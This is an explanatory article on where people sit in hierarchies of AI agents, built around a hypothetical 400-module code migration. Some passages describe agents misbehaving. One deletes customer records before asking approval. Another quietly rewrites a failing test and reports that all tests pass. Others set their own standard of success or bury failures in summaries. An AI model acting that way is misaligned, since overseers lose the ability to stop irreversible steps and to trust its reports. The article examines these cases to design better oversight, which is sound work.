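# Human Oversight Roles in Multi-Agent AI Systems: Where People Sit in Agent Hierarchies and What It Does to Throughput and Safety

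## What positions can a person hold in a hierarchy of AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over several steps towards a goal. For example, an agent can rename a file rather than just explain how to do it, as a chatbot would. The model is usually a large language model, a program that produces text. The tools are other programs that act on that text to search the web, edit files, run commands or send messages.

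Developers increasingly run agents in groups. A lead agent, also called an orchestrator, splits a task into parts, assigns them to sub-agents and combines their results. In an agent hierarchy, each level assigns work to the level below and reports to the level above. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its Research feature on this pattern, with a lead agent that delegates to specialised sub-agents working in parallel.

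A person's position in a hierarchy of AI agents is the point in the work at which they decide, observe or can intervene. One person can write the instructions and return when the work is finished, while another watches the whole run and approves or rejects each command. The position determines what the person knows, what they can still stop, and how long the agents sit idle.

A software company, for example, has a product made of 400 fairly self-contained pieces of code, called modules. It wants to move them from an old framework, the shared code that handles common jobs such as page layout and database access, to a new one. One human engineer gives the job to a lead agent, which reads the code, works out which modules depend on which, and divides them among ten coding agents, about forty each. A coding agent rewrites a module, runs its tests (small programs that check whether the module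 still behaves as it should), and reports back. The lead agent merges the changes, and then the new version goes live to customers.

Nearly all of this is easy to undo because the company's version-control system keeps every earlier version of the code. But a few modules read customer records, which the new framework needs in a different format. At some point an agent will convert those records and delete the old copies, and that step will not be easy to undo.

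The migration example is a little more favorable to agents than most coding work would be, because much the same change recurs 400 times, which suits a hierarchy. When Anthropic described its Research system, it cautioned that most coding tasks have fewer truly parallel parts than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating with one another in real time.

### Seven positions in order of time

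The engineer can hold any of seven positions in this migration, or several at once.

| Position | What the person sees | What the person can still prevent | Do the agents wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction: sets goals, priorities, limits and standards of success | The old code and the task; no agent work yet | Anything, but only in general terms | Yes, they have not started |
| Plan approval: accepts, edits or rejects the plan | The order of the modules, the split among ten agents, the steps the lead agent foresees | Any step that appears in the plan | Yes, all of them |
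| Action approval: allows or refuses single actions | One proposed action, such as a command that deletes records | That action | The agent that proposed it waits; the other nine go on |
| Monitoring: watches and can interrupt | A live stream of actions, messages and test results | Whatever has not yet happened when she presses stop | No |
| Escalation: receives only certain cases | The cases that a rule or an agent picks out | The pending step in those cases | Usually only the agent with the case |
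| Result review: checks finished work before use | The changed code and its test results | Release to customers, but no side effect of the work itself | The finished modules wait; the agents can start on others |
| Audit: examines records after the work has taken effect | Logs, and whatever consequences have come to light | Only a repetition | No |

Direction affects more of the work than any other position, but the person giving it has the least information. The engineer can say that the payment modules come last, that a module is finished when all its old tests pass, and that no agent may delete customer records. She decides this before anyone knows which modules will cause trouble. If she writes a limit into the instructions, she relies on the model to follow it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative, in which developers encode permissions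 as explicit rules in the harness, the software that surrounds the model and carries out its commands. The harness then blocks whatever the rules forbid.

Plan approval varies in how much control it gives the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sketches how an agent with the same model and tools could handle its plan in different designs. The user might edit the plan directly, the user might ask the agent to revise it, or the agent might display the plan and proceed. Only the first two are plan approval, because the third gives the user no chance to refuse. Even with real approval, the user can review only what the plan mentions. If the lead agent's plan reads "migrate payment modules" and omits the deletion of old records, an engineer who approves the plan also allows the deletion without knowing about it.

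Action approval closes that gap but generates many requests. Under this arrangement, which Zhou and colleagues call pre-execution approval, the agent pauses before each potentially consequential action and asks for confirmation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has permission modes that range from full autonomy to user approval of every tool call. If each module takes 25 actions and the engineer must approve every one, the engineer would receive 10,000 requests. This would probably cause approval fatigue, a decline in care as requests accumulate. Most designs therefore require approval only for listed kinds of action.

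When a person monitors agents, they never wait for her, so her control depends on what she can do when she sees something wrong. Feng and colleagues describe several options. A user may pause the agent at a step, request changes to earlier work, and then let it continue or run the step again. The user may also take over the work. Their most autonomous design leaves the user only a log to read and an emergency switch that shuts off all agent activity. In the migration, the engineer using that switch would have to halt all ten coding agents to stop one from damaging a single module. The number of agents she can follow is a separate limit that depends on fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep usefully busy.

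In both escalation and action approval, an engineer answers questions from agents. Action approval uses a fixed rule to stop every action of a certain kind, while escalation lets agents work alone until something marks a case as unusual. Zhou and colleagues list sensitive data, irreversible operations and confidence below a threshold as typical triggers. Some triggers are as mechanical as an approval rule, but others depend on the agent's own estimate of its work. If a coding agent is confidently wrong about a module, the engineer hears nothing, just as she would if the module were correct. Feng and colleagues count this among the open problems of such designs, since an agent may struggle to determine reliably which actions are consequential.

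Result review works unusually well for code. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that version control shows a reviewer exactly which lines changed, tests check part of the intended behaviour, and a team can often reverse a failed change. They also note that when an agent writes the tests as well as the code, the tests can share its mistaken assumptions. A result review also comes too late to prevent harm done while the agent was working. The engineer can reject the rewritten payment module, but that won't restore the old customer records.

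An audit can help with the next migration and establish who or what caused a fault, provided the records are good enough, but it can't prevent faults in the migration it examines. Zhou and colleagues describe logs of every model call, tool call and branch in the agent's decisions, with traces that link each action to what led to it. An auditor can use such a trace to find which coding agent broke a module and what instruction it was following, whereas a log of finished tasks shows only when the module was marked done.

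Designers rarely limit a person to one position. Magentic-UI, a research prototype that Zhu and Cai discuss, lets a user plan with the agents, approve risky actions and verify the final answer.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much writing about oversight uses fewer terms, much of it borrowed from the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons into three categories. Human-in-the-loop weapons can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override them. Human-out-of-the-loop weapons can do both without any human input or interaction.

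Action approval is the clearest case of a person being "in the loop". Plan approval and result review also count under a generous definition, because in each of them something waits for a person. Monitoring is "on the loop", and a system with only an audit leaves the person "out of the loop". Escalation fits no single term, because if 20 of the 400 modules lead to an escalation, the engineer is in the loop for those 20 and out of it for the other 380. Direction fits none of the three terms, although an engineer who does nothing else may still have made the most important decisions in the project.

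The phrase "human in the loop" also has several meanings. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace three of them to different fields. In aviation, the human must prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the human gives feedback that developers use to train the next model. A vendor who promises a human in the loop could mean any of these, and a person who only labels examples for a future model does not stop any of the current system's actions. Mitchell and colleagues add that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable, which is a problem for rules that require human oversight, such as the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

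The coarseness causes the most trouble where timing matters. Suppose a coding agent converts the customer records, deletes the old copies, and then tells the engineer that the records are converted and asks whether to continue with the next batch. On paper there is a human in the loop, because she was prompted and her decision was logged. But the agent had already deleted the old copies, so for that step the prompt was only a notice and gave her no control. Zhu and Cai list prompts that arrive after the meaningful decision among the ways approval fails. They also warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

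A rough condition separates control from notice. Let *n* be the moment at which the person learns of an act, *d* the time she needs to understand it and respond, and *i* the moment at which the act becomes irreversible. She controls the act only if

*n* + *d* < *i*

and only if her response actually stops it. Under action approval the system guarantees the inequality by waiting: the act cannot begin until her answer comes. Under monitoring nothing guarantees it. A deletion that takes two seconds is over before an engineer who needs a minute to grasp it can reach the button. A badly rewritten module, on the other hand, does no lasting harm until release, which may be days away, so the same engineer at the same screen has ample control over it. "On the loop" describes her equally well in both cases.

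Human Rights Watch recognized a version of this problem in weapons. Its definition of a fully autonomous weapon includes systems with a human on the loop if supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. That is a sensible fix, but it means accepting that the label "on the loop" doesn't show how much control the human has.

### From levels of automation to levels of autonomy

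Engineers faced these questions long before language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and in particular what they called supervisory control, in which a person directs a machine that can sense, decide and act by itself for short periods under restricted conditions. The person monitors the machine and occasionally takes over or reprograms it. With one experimental arm of those years, an operator could record the movements for taking a nut off a bolt, have the computer repeat them, and pull on the control stick to take back control of the arm.

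Sheridan and Verplank also proposed ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything. The middle levels are most relevant to agents. In the usual wording, the computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level seven, it acts and then informs the person. The message about the deleted records looked like a level-five request for approval, but the action had already been taken, as at level seven.

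Sheridan and his coauthor wrote the list to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not, according to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, and Sheridan responds in the book that the list was never meant to give any.

A single scale is also limited because it treats a job as one thing to automate more or less. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the job into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. These four levels can describe the migration more precisely than a single number from one to ten. The engineer may leave reading the code and analysing dependencies entirely to agents, decide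 the order of the modules herself, and let agents rewrite code freely but not delete records.

The car industry later drew up its own levels of driving automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, follows the line from undersea arms through cars to AI agents, and there it adopts the scale of Feng and colleagues. That scale has five levels, each named after the role of the user:

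- As an operator, the user makes the plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- As a collaborator, the user shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over its work at any time.
- As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or an action that needs consent.
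- As an observer, the user has the log and the off-switch.

Each role combines several of the seven positions. An approver, for example, gives direction at the start, when the user may list the actions that need approval, and then holds the action approval and escalation positions. Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy. A very capable agent can operate at a low level if its developer makes it consult the user before every step, and a weak agent can run unattended on a simple job. To measure autonomy, they propose letting an agent attempt a set of tasks alone, adding help step by step until it passes some threshold of success, and assigning the level based on the help it needed. This method is in slight tension with their main claim, because the amount of help an agent needs may reflect its capability rather than the developer's choice.

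The same name or number can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of these scales, includes two that use "consultant" in opposite ways. In one, the AI is the consultant and does substantive work only when a human calls on it, whereas in the scale of Feng and colleagues, the human is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative.

Zhu and Cai object to a single ladder because they think it conflates the things that most affect risk: how much authority a system has, how long its tasks and permissions last, and how directly it acts on the world. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) avoids part of this problem by separating whether an agent may take part in an action from how independently the action may proceed. At its level A2, an agent acts only after human approval or an equivalent outside confirmation.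 At A3 it acts alone within fixed limits, and at A4 it may also delegate limited authority to subordinates. In the migration, the lead agent would be at A4, while a coding agent could reasonably be at A3 for module code and at A2 for customer records. It therefore makes more sense to assign a level to each kind of action than to the system as a whole.

### The same position at different levels of the hierarchy

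When agents delegate work, the seven positions do not specify who checks whom. In the migration, "plan approval" could mean that the engineer approves the lead agent's plan, that she approves a plan from each of the ten coding agents, or that the lead agent approves the coding agents' plans and she sees none of them.

In WorkBuddy, a system for running teams of agents, an AI agent can already approve another agent's plans. In an example from its documentation, a user asks for a team member to rework the login module and requires a plan before any code changes. The member sends its plan to the lead agent, which either approves it or rejects it with comments for the member to revise and resubmit. Feng and colleagues define a user as any entity, human or AI, that issues the initial request. A chatbot that consults a medical agent is therefore that agent's user, and their "approver" need not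 be a person. A company's statement that all plans are approved before execution is thus incomplete unless it specifies who or what approves them.

Restrictions on a lead agent do not automatically apply to the agents below it. WorkBuddy has a mode that confines the lead agent to coordination, so that it cannot edit files or run commands, but its sub-agents keep full access to their tools by default. An engineer could choose her own position in the hierarchy well and still wrongly assume that restricting the lead agent restricts the whole team. These products are also still changing. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a similar feature as experimental and off by default.

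A person higher in the hierarchy sees less of the work, because each level passes on a summary of what it received. Suppose each of the 400 modules needs 200 changed lines of code, and a coding agent reports on each module in ten lines. The 80,000 changed lines then produce 4,000 lines of reports, which the lead agent condenses into 80 lines for the engineer, one for every thousand lines of changed code. These figures are invented, but any summary short enough to be useful will have a similar ratio.

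The lost detail can include decisions. Suppose a coding agent finds that a date-handling test fails after the rewrite. It concludes that the test is outdated, changes it, and reports that the module is converted and all tests pass. The lead agent reports that all forty modules in the batch pass their tests, and the engineer reads that 400 of 400 modules have passed. These statements are all true, but the first report left out the decision to change the test, which the engineer might well have wanted to make herself. Mitchell and colleagues warn that when planning, executing and evaluating agents interact, important information can be obscured before anyone sees an output. They also note that agents in a team sometimes fail to pass on what another agent needs, and that an agent's report can conceal a failure. Zhu and Cai add that dividing work into roles, despite its advantages, can hide which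 component made a consequential choice.

Moving the engineer down to the coding agents would restore the detail but give her ten agents to oversee instead of one. She can instead oversee different decisions at different levels. For example, she can approve the lead agent's plan, leave the plans for ordinary modules to the lead agent, and have the coding agents send any request to delete customer records directly to her, with the exact command attached.

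## How is direction divided from execution in working systems?

The engineer in the migration can choose the order of the modules and leave the code to the agents. Records of real use show that many people divide the work in about the same way. Most of these records cover one person working with one agent, so they are only indirect evidence about hierarchies.

### What users of coding agents decide

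In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how much freedom people give Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without waiting for permission, in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions or more, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one message from the user.)

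People who trust the agent more also interrupt it more, because once they stop approving every action, they can no longer stop a bad one by refusing it and have to interrupt instead. Experienced users seem to be moving from approving actions to monitoring the agent. It is harder to tell how well they monitor, because a turn without an interruption looks the same in the data whether or not the user watched it closely.

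Claude Code also pauses to ask for clarification, and on the most complex tasks it does so more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a repost of the study's main findings. In the longest 0.1% of turns, the time it worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, but the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

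Experience may not have caused the rise in auto-approval. Claude Code's default settings at the time required approval for every action, and Anthropic acknowledged, in text reposted by The Greek Courier, that some users may simply have been changing the settings to suit their preferences. The figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone in that group who had reached 750 sessions by February had run roughly five a day, and such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Under the current default, users on most individual and team plans no longer approve each action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, so a high rate of automatic approval is now weaker evidence of trust.

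Approval settings show who must approve an action, but not who made the decisions behind it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured who made those decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take or what counts as done, while execution decisions concerned which files to change, what code to write or which commands to run. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each transcript, classified them and attributed each one to the user or to Claude.

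These are counts of decisions, so rebuilding a payment system weighs as much as adding a button. The 30% of planning that users leave to Claude can include deciding when the task is done. An agent that sets its own standard of success can meet it without doing what the user wanted.

Users also give direction throughout the session, so they can see some results before giving the next instruction. A typical session has about four turns, and Claude takes around ten actions, occasionally more than 100, after each user message. It takes about eight actions per turn when users make more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude makes more than 80% of the planning decisions.

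People who know the subject get more out of each instruction. The model also rated each user's expertise in the task, so an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce could count as an expert without knowing the programming language. In novice sessions, a message led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. When Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, novices reached verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written in 19% of cases, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

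Good direction is probably part of why agents succeed, but the model inferred users' expertise from the same transcripts in which it judged success. One signal of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round, so a session that went well could make its user look more expert. The results for managers are similarly hard to interpret. In sessions that produced code, managers had the highest verified success of any large occupation, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggests that skill at managing people may carry over to agents, or that managers may just be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success.

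Only about 5% of the sessions consisted of testing code or orchestrating other agents and automated pipelines. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which an agent runs without a conversation. The 70/20 split therefore describes a person working alongside an agent and doesn't show how work is normally divided in a hierarchy.

### Levels of automation in Anthropic's own research

Anthropic's staff work with agents on a larger scale. In September 2026, the company released an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out, as part of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

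The most important boundary is between AL3, where people and AI collaborate, and AL4, where the AI leads. At AL4, a person gives a high-level goal, Claude does most of the work from start to finish, and the person supervises, checks and makes the final decision. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026) retells Anthropic's example of a data pipeline that fails overnight. An engineer gives Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, handles any new problems, runs the pipeline again, compares the results and writes an explanation. The engineer gives the direction, may monitor the work and reviews the result, but she doesn't approve a plan or individual actions.

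By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. So nearly two thirds was at AL3, where people still took part.

Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks found in internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, sorted into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level, so a Claude model was judging how much Claude models do. Anthropic also concedes that the line between collaboration and AI leadership is subjective. The 26% depends entirely on that line, so a more generous evaluator could raise it without any change in how people work. The absence of AL5 is a more reliable result,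 since it is easier to tell whether a person took part at all than who led.

Outsiders have little to check these figures against. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

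Nobody approves individual actions because there are too many of them. About 30,000 agents work on research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, and in August they made more than a billion decisions, or over 370 a second. Automated monitors screen the actions before they take effect. The agents also delegate tasks to one another and correct one another's mistakes through a shared messaging system, so some of what looks like execution to an engineer is an agent directing other agents.

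### What people contributed to AI mathematics

Some mathematics papers describe who did what, so they show individual decisions that averages like these hide. On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind released two number theory papers by Cogentic, a system of agents running on an internal version of the Gemini 4 model. The only human mathematician who worked with it was Carlo Pagano of Concordia University, who is also a visiting researcher at DeepMind.

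The main result concerns how numbers factor. Every whole number breaks into primes in exactly one way, but this can fail in larger number systems called quadratic fields. A finite group called the class group measures how badly it fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of these groups. One prediction is that, for any odd prime ℓ, the number of elements in the class group that give the identity when ℓ copies of the element are combined should average exactly 2 across imaginary quadratic fields. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved the case ℓ = 3 in 1971, and the agents proved ℓ = 5.

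The result came in stages, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), which draws on the paper's section on human–AI collaboration. The agents first showed that the average grows no faster than a power of a logarithm, then that it stays below a fixed bound. That was already new, and the system could have stopped there, but the research team pushed it towards the exact value. The agents then proved that the average is greater than 1 and finally that it equals 2.

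Pagano's largest contribution came after the proof existed. He worked through it and extracted the idea that made it succeed. If *x* is one of the elements for ℓ = 5, the agents paired it with a second element *y* and replaced one condition of degree five with two linked relations:

2*x* = *y* and 2*y* = −*x*

Together these force 5*x* = 0, but their total degree is only three, which put the problem within reach of techniques like those for ℓ = 3. Pagano generalised the trick to every odd prime by adding further elements and describing the relations among them as a lattice, a regular grid of points. He then gave the general method back to the agents, which used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and to prove the results in the second paper. One of those results is that a positive proportion of quadratic fields have a class number (the size of the class group) divisible by three. Another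 DeepMind system, Aletheia 2, used the same approach to improve the known bound for ℓ = 7.

Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes all of this as the system's work under Pagano's guidance. That is accurate, but it could suggest that he supplied the strategy for ℓ = 5, which he actually learned from the agents. People supplied a more demanding goal for that proof. Pagano then reviewed the result so thoroughly that his review became the direction for the next round of work.

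People sometimes contribute less than that. On 25 November 2026 Google released six other Cogentic papers, and Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* that no person was involved beyond the initial prompt. One paper gives a method for factoring whole numbers with a better proven speed than the previous record, which dated from 1992. The prompt is still direction, and it provides more direction in mathematics than it would elsewhere because a precise question largely determines what would count as an answer, while a request for a "better" payment module leaves much more undecided.

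Earlier human research also contributes, and is easy to overlook. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents reached a proposed solution to a major mathematical problem in 88 hours, but Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, asks how much of the credit belongs to the people whose work came before. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concludes that researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. The Cohen–Lenstra work supports the claims about agenda and interpretation, but in that case the agents found the strategy that mattered.

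### Directing by editing the plan

Pagano could direct the agents with a few broad goals because little is lost by discarding a proof. In the migration, where a wrong step may delete records, the engineer may want to give more detailed direction before any step runs, which she can do by editing the lead agent's plan.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) observes that people often struggle with such plans, which are complex and opaque, and that existing designs tend to let users check only the final output. The paper classifies possible edits by mode, scope and level. The mode is semantic if the user describes the change in words, and structural if the user changes the plan's steps directly. The scope is global if the edit applies to the whole plan, and targeted if it applies to a selected part. The level is high if the edit changes the broad approach, and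 low if it changes a detail.

Suppose the plan puts the payment modules third. The engineer could write, "Leave anything that touches money until the end." This semantic, global, high-level edit takes her five seconds, but the lead agent has to work out which steps it affects. The agent may miss a module that calculates refunds, or rearrange a part of the plan she was happy with. Alternatively, she could find the step that converts customer records, move it to the end herself and add a requirement for her approval. This structural, targeted, low-level edit does exactly what she intended, but with 400 modules she could easily overlook another step that needed the same treatment.

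He and colleagues built these options into a prototype, AMBIPOM, and ran a user study. Participants combined different kinds of edit and traded off effort, control and risk as they worked. The researchers also tested how language models revise plans under different scopes and revision strategies, which matters because the result of an edit in words depends on how well the model revises the plan.

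It would make sense for the engineer to state her preferences in words and set her limits through direct edits. She may lose the records if the lead agent misreads a limit on deletion, but only some time if it misreads a preference about the order of ordinary modules.

### Who should organise the agents?

A plan also determines how many agents work on a task, what each does and who reports to whom. Ethan Mollick, who studies management at the Wharton School, writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* (October 2026) that agents now do this organising themselves. If that is right, the engineer can state her goal and let the lead agent decide whether it needs ten coding agents or fifty.

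Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) argue for deliberate design in *The New Science of Managing Agents*. They take ideas from research on human organisations and test them on agents, but cautiously, because agents differ from employees in relevant ways. A manager can copy an agent, or rewind it and try again. But agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a team of them has less independent judgement than a team of people.

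Their main experiment used the OpenAI model GPT-6.1 Sol and 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a collection of research-level mathematics. Agents working independently solved 35% of the problems, and a team of four solved 57%. The researchers had noticed that collaborating agents tend to settle too early on one line of reasoning, which they call an idea basin. Their phased system, which makes the agents explore alternatives and then has a team check each promising answer, solved 78%.

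On 23 problems, these percentages correspond to about 8, 13 and 18 solutions. Each problem counts for more than four percentage points, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but ten extra solutions are unlikely to be luck alone. The researchers also found that no structure was best for every task. They arranged the same ten agents as one group or as separate teams, and the better arrangement for a given task gained up to 13 points.

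A hierarchy can also make things worse. *An Empirical Comparison of Multi-Agent LLM Architectural Patterns* (Agha and Miqdad, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, compared three designs for writing unit tests, which check small pieces of code: a single agent, a sequence of agents that each passed its work to the next, and a hierarchy with a supervisor. Each design attempted the same 30 tasks three times.

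| Design | Success rate | Mean cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 81.1% | $0.083 | $0.10 |
| Sequence | 92.2% | $0.089 | $0.10 |
| Hierarchy | 54.4% | $0.308 | $0.57 |

The last column divides cost by success rate. By that measure, each usable result from the hierarchy cost nearly six times as much as one from the others. Agha and Miqdad read a sample of the agents' exchanges and found that in every failed hierarchical task, information got stuck or lost at the supervisor. The engineer in the migration faces the same problem when she reads 80 lines about 80,000 changed lines of code, but here it affected the agents themselves, since workers can't test for details they never receive.

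This result is limited evidence against hierarchies in general. The thesis used one benchmark and one model, Claude Sonnet 4, which is now well behind the best, and did not tune the prompts for each design. Writing tests for a small piece of code also leaves a supervisor with little to divide; the 400 modules are a much better fit. The thesis does show that a supervisor adds overhead, and that a task must offer enough parallel work to outweigh it.

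Cogentic suggests how designed organisation and self-organisation can coexist. In each round, a controlling agent splits the problem into several directions, and independent provers explore them in parallel. One group of reviewers then examines each draft, while another compares the drafts to find shared blind spots. Reviewers must assume every step is wrong and every citation false until proven otherwise. If a draft fails, the system saves its valid intermediate results in a permanent ledger and records dead ends so that agents don't repeat them.

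The controlling agent has considerable freedom to assign work, but it may not hold mathematical opinions, so it can't guess the answer or favour a route. This rule makes sense if idea basins are a real danger, because a controlling agent with a favourite approach could send every prover down it. People wrote the rule, and the agents organise each round within it.

Mollick's claim remains open. In both the ArXivMath experiment and the thesis, the researchers chose all the arrangements they compared, so neither shows how well agents would have organised themselves. A fair test would compare a structure designed by people with one designed by the lead agent, using the same model and budget. For now, the engineer has good reason to let the lead agent divide up the modules but to write the checking and reporting rules herself.

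### Does direction have to stay human?

People who insist that humans must keep setting direction may mean that agents are bad at choosing goals, or that agents have no authority to choose them. These claims often appear together, but experiments can test only the one about ability.

Recent tests show that agents have weak judgement in open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents handled all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble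 recognising which findings were important. They also rated their own output above better human work.

That last weakness is the most troubling for anyone who wants to hand direction to an agent, because whoever sets a goal usually also judges whether the work has met it, and an agent biased towards its own output would judge poorly. OpenAI seems to have found a similar gap. 吕 identifies deciding what to do as the weakest part of OpenAI's automated research and reports that people often have to step in on tasks longer than four hours.

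These samples are small, however, and the ability is improving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares its models' progress to a career in which a junior employee fixes an export button that someone else has reported as broken, a more experienced one investigates why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. Models may already be ahead of people on the middle kind of work. According to gentic.news's report on the essay, Anthropic compared human and model choices of the next step in research sessions, and the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But someone had already chosen the goal of those sessions, which takes a different skill from choosing a good next step towards it. The essay still treats knowing which problems matter, and when an approach is a dead end, as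 human strengths.

So the case from ability is sound for now in open-ended research and weaker in mathematics, but it could stop holding as agents improve. The case from authority would apply even to much better agents. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this second case in *The Ineliminable Anchor* for AI systems that serve human purposes. They use "anchor" for any point at which outside information or human-authorised standards enter a system, and argue that a system's own records can't always show whether it is still pursuing the right goal.

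The proof starts with two runs that leave identical records, although only one stayed faithful to its goal. A monitor that reads only the records must give the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same records doesn't help. In the migration, two companies could have identical code and logs of deleted customer records, while only one was legally free to delete the old copies. No agent could tell from the logs which company that was.

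This shows that the missing information has to come from outside the record, but not that a person has to supply it. Another agent with access to the company's legal obligations could do so. Li and colleagues accept this and are content to automate checks that have proved reliable. But they argue that only people and institutions should have the power to set and revise the goal, because the system exists to serve human purposes. The conclusion is hard to avoid if one accepts that premise, but no experiment on research judgement supports or undermines it.

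They also work out how far apart the anchors can be. Divide the agents' work into units, such as one cycle of editing and testing, and let *p* be the lowest probability that a unit is correct when all the units before it were correct. A stretch of *L* units is then entirely correct with probability at least *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. If that figure must not fall below a target τ, the longest permissible stretch is

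*L*\* = ⌊ln τ / ln *p*⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the agents can complete 13 units before the next anchor. A task of 100 units then needs eight anchors. If each one corrects a faulty stretch with probability 0.99 and leaves correct work alone, the chance that a fault gets past at least one of them is at most 3.8%.

These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and the reassuring result depends heavily on the 0.99. If each anchor corrected only half of the faulty stretches, the same formula would put the limit at about 89%. The engineer could still lose control of the result if she fails to notice errors, even if she keeps full authority over the goal and returns to the work as often as the model requires.

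## How many agents can one person supervise?

When an engineer supervising ten agents stops to check one agent's module, the other nine keep working, and some may finish and need her before she is done. The more agents she runs, the longer they wait for her. The number she can keep usefully busy is called her fan-out. Robotics researchers developed this measure in the early 2000s to work out how many robots one operator could run.

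### Neglect time and interaction time

Fan-out depends on neglect time and interaction time. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long the person must then spend with the robot to bring it back to its best performance.

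Suppose a coding agent works on a module for 30 minutes and then stops until the engineer has reviewed it, which takes her 5 minutes. While that agent works on its next module, she has time for six reviews of other agents' modules. Counting the first agent as well, she can keep seven busy:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 30/5 + 1 = 7

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reach the same number from the share of a person's attention that one robot takes up. Here the share is 5 minutes in every 35, or one seventh, so seven agents take up all of the person's attention.

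With seven agents, the engineer reviews modules without a break and finishes 12 an hour. Adding more agents would not raise that rate, so the 400 modules will take her at least 33 hours.

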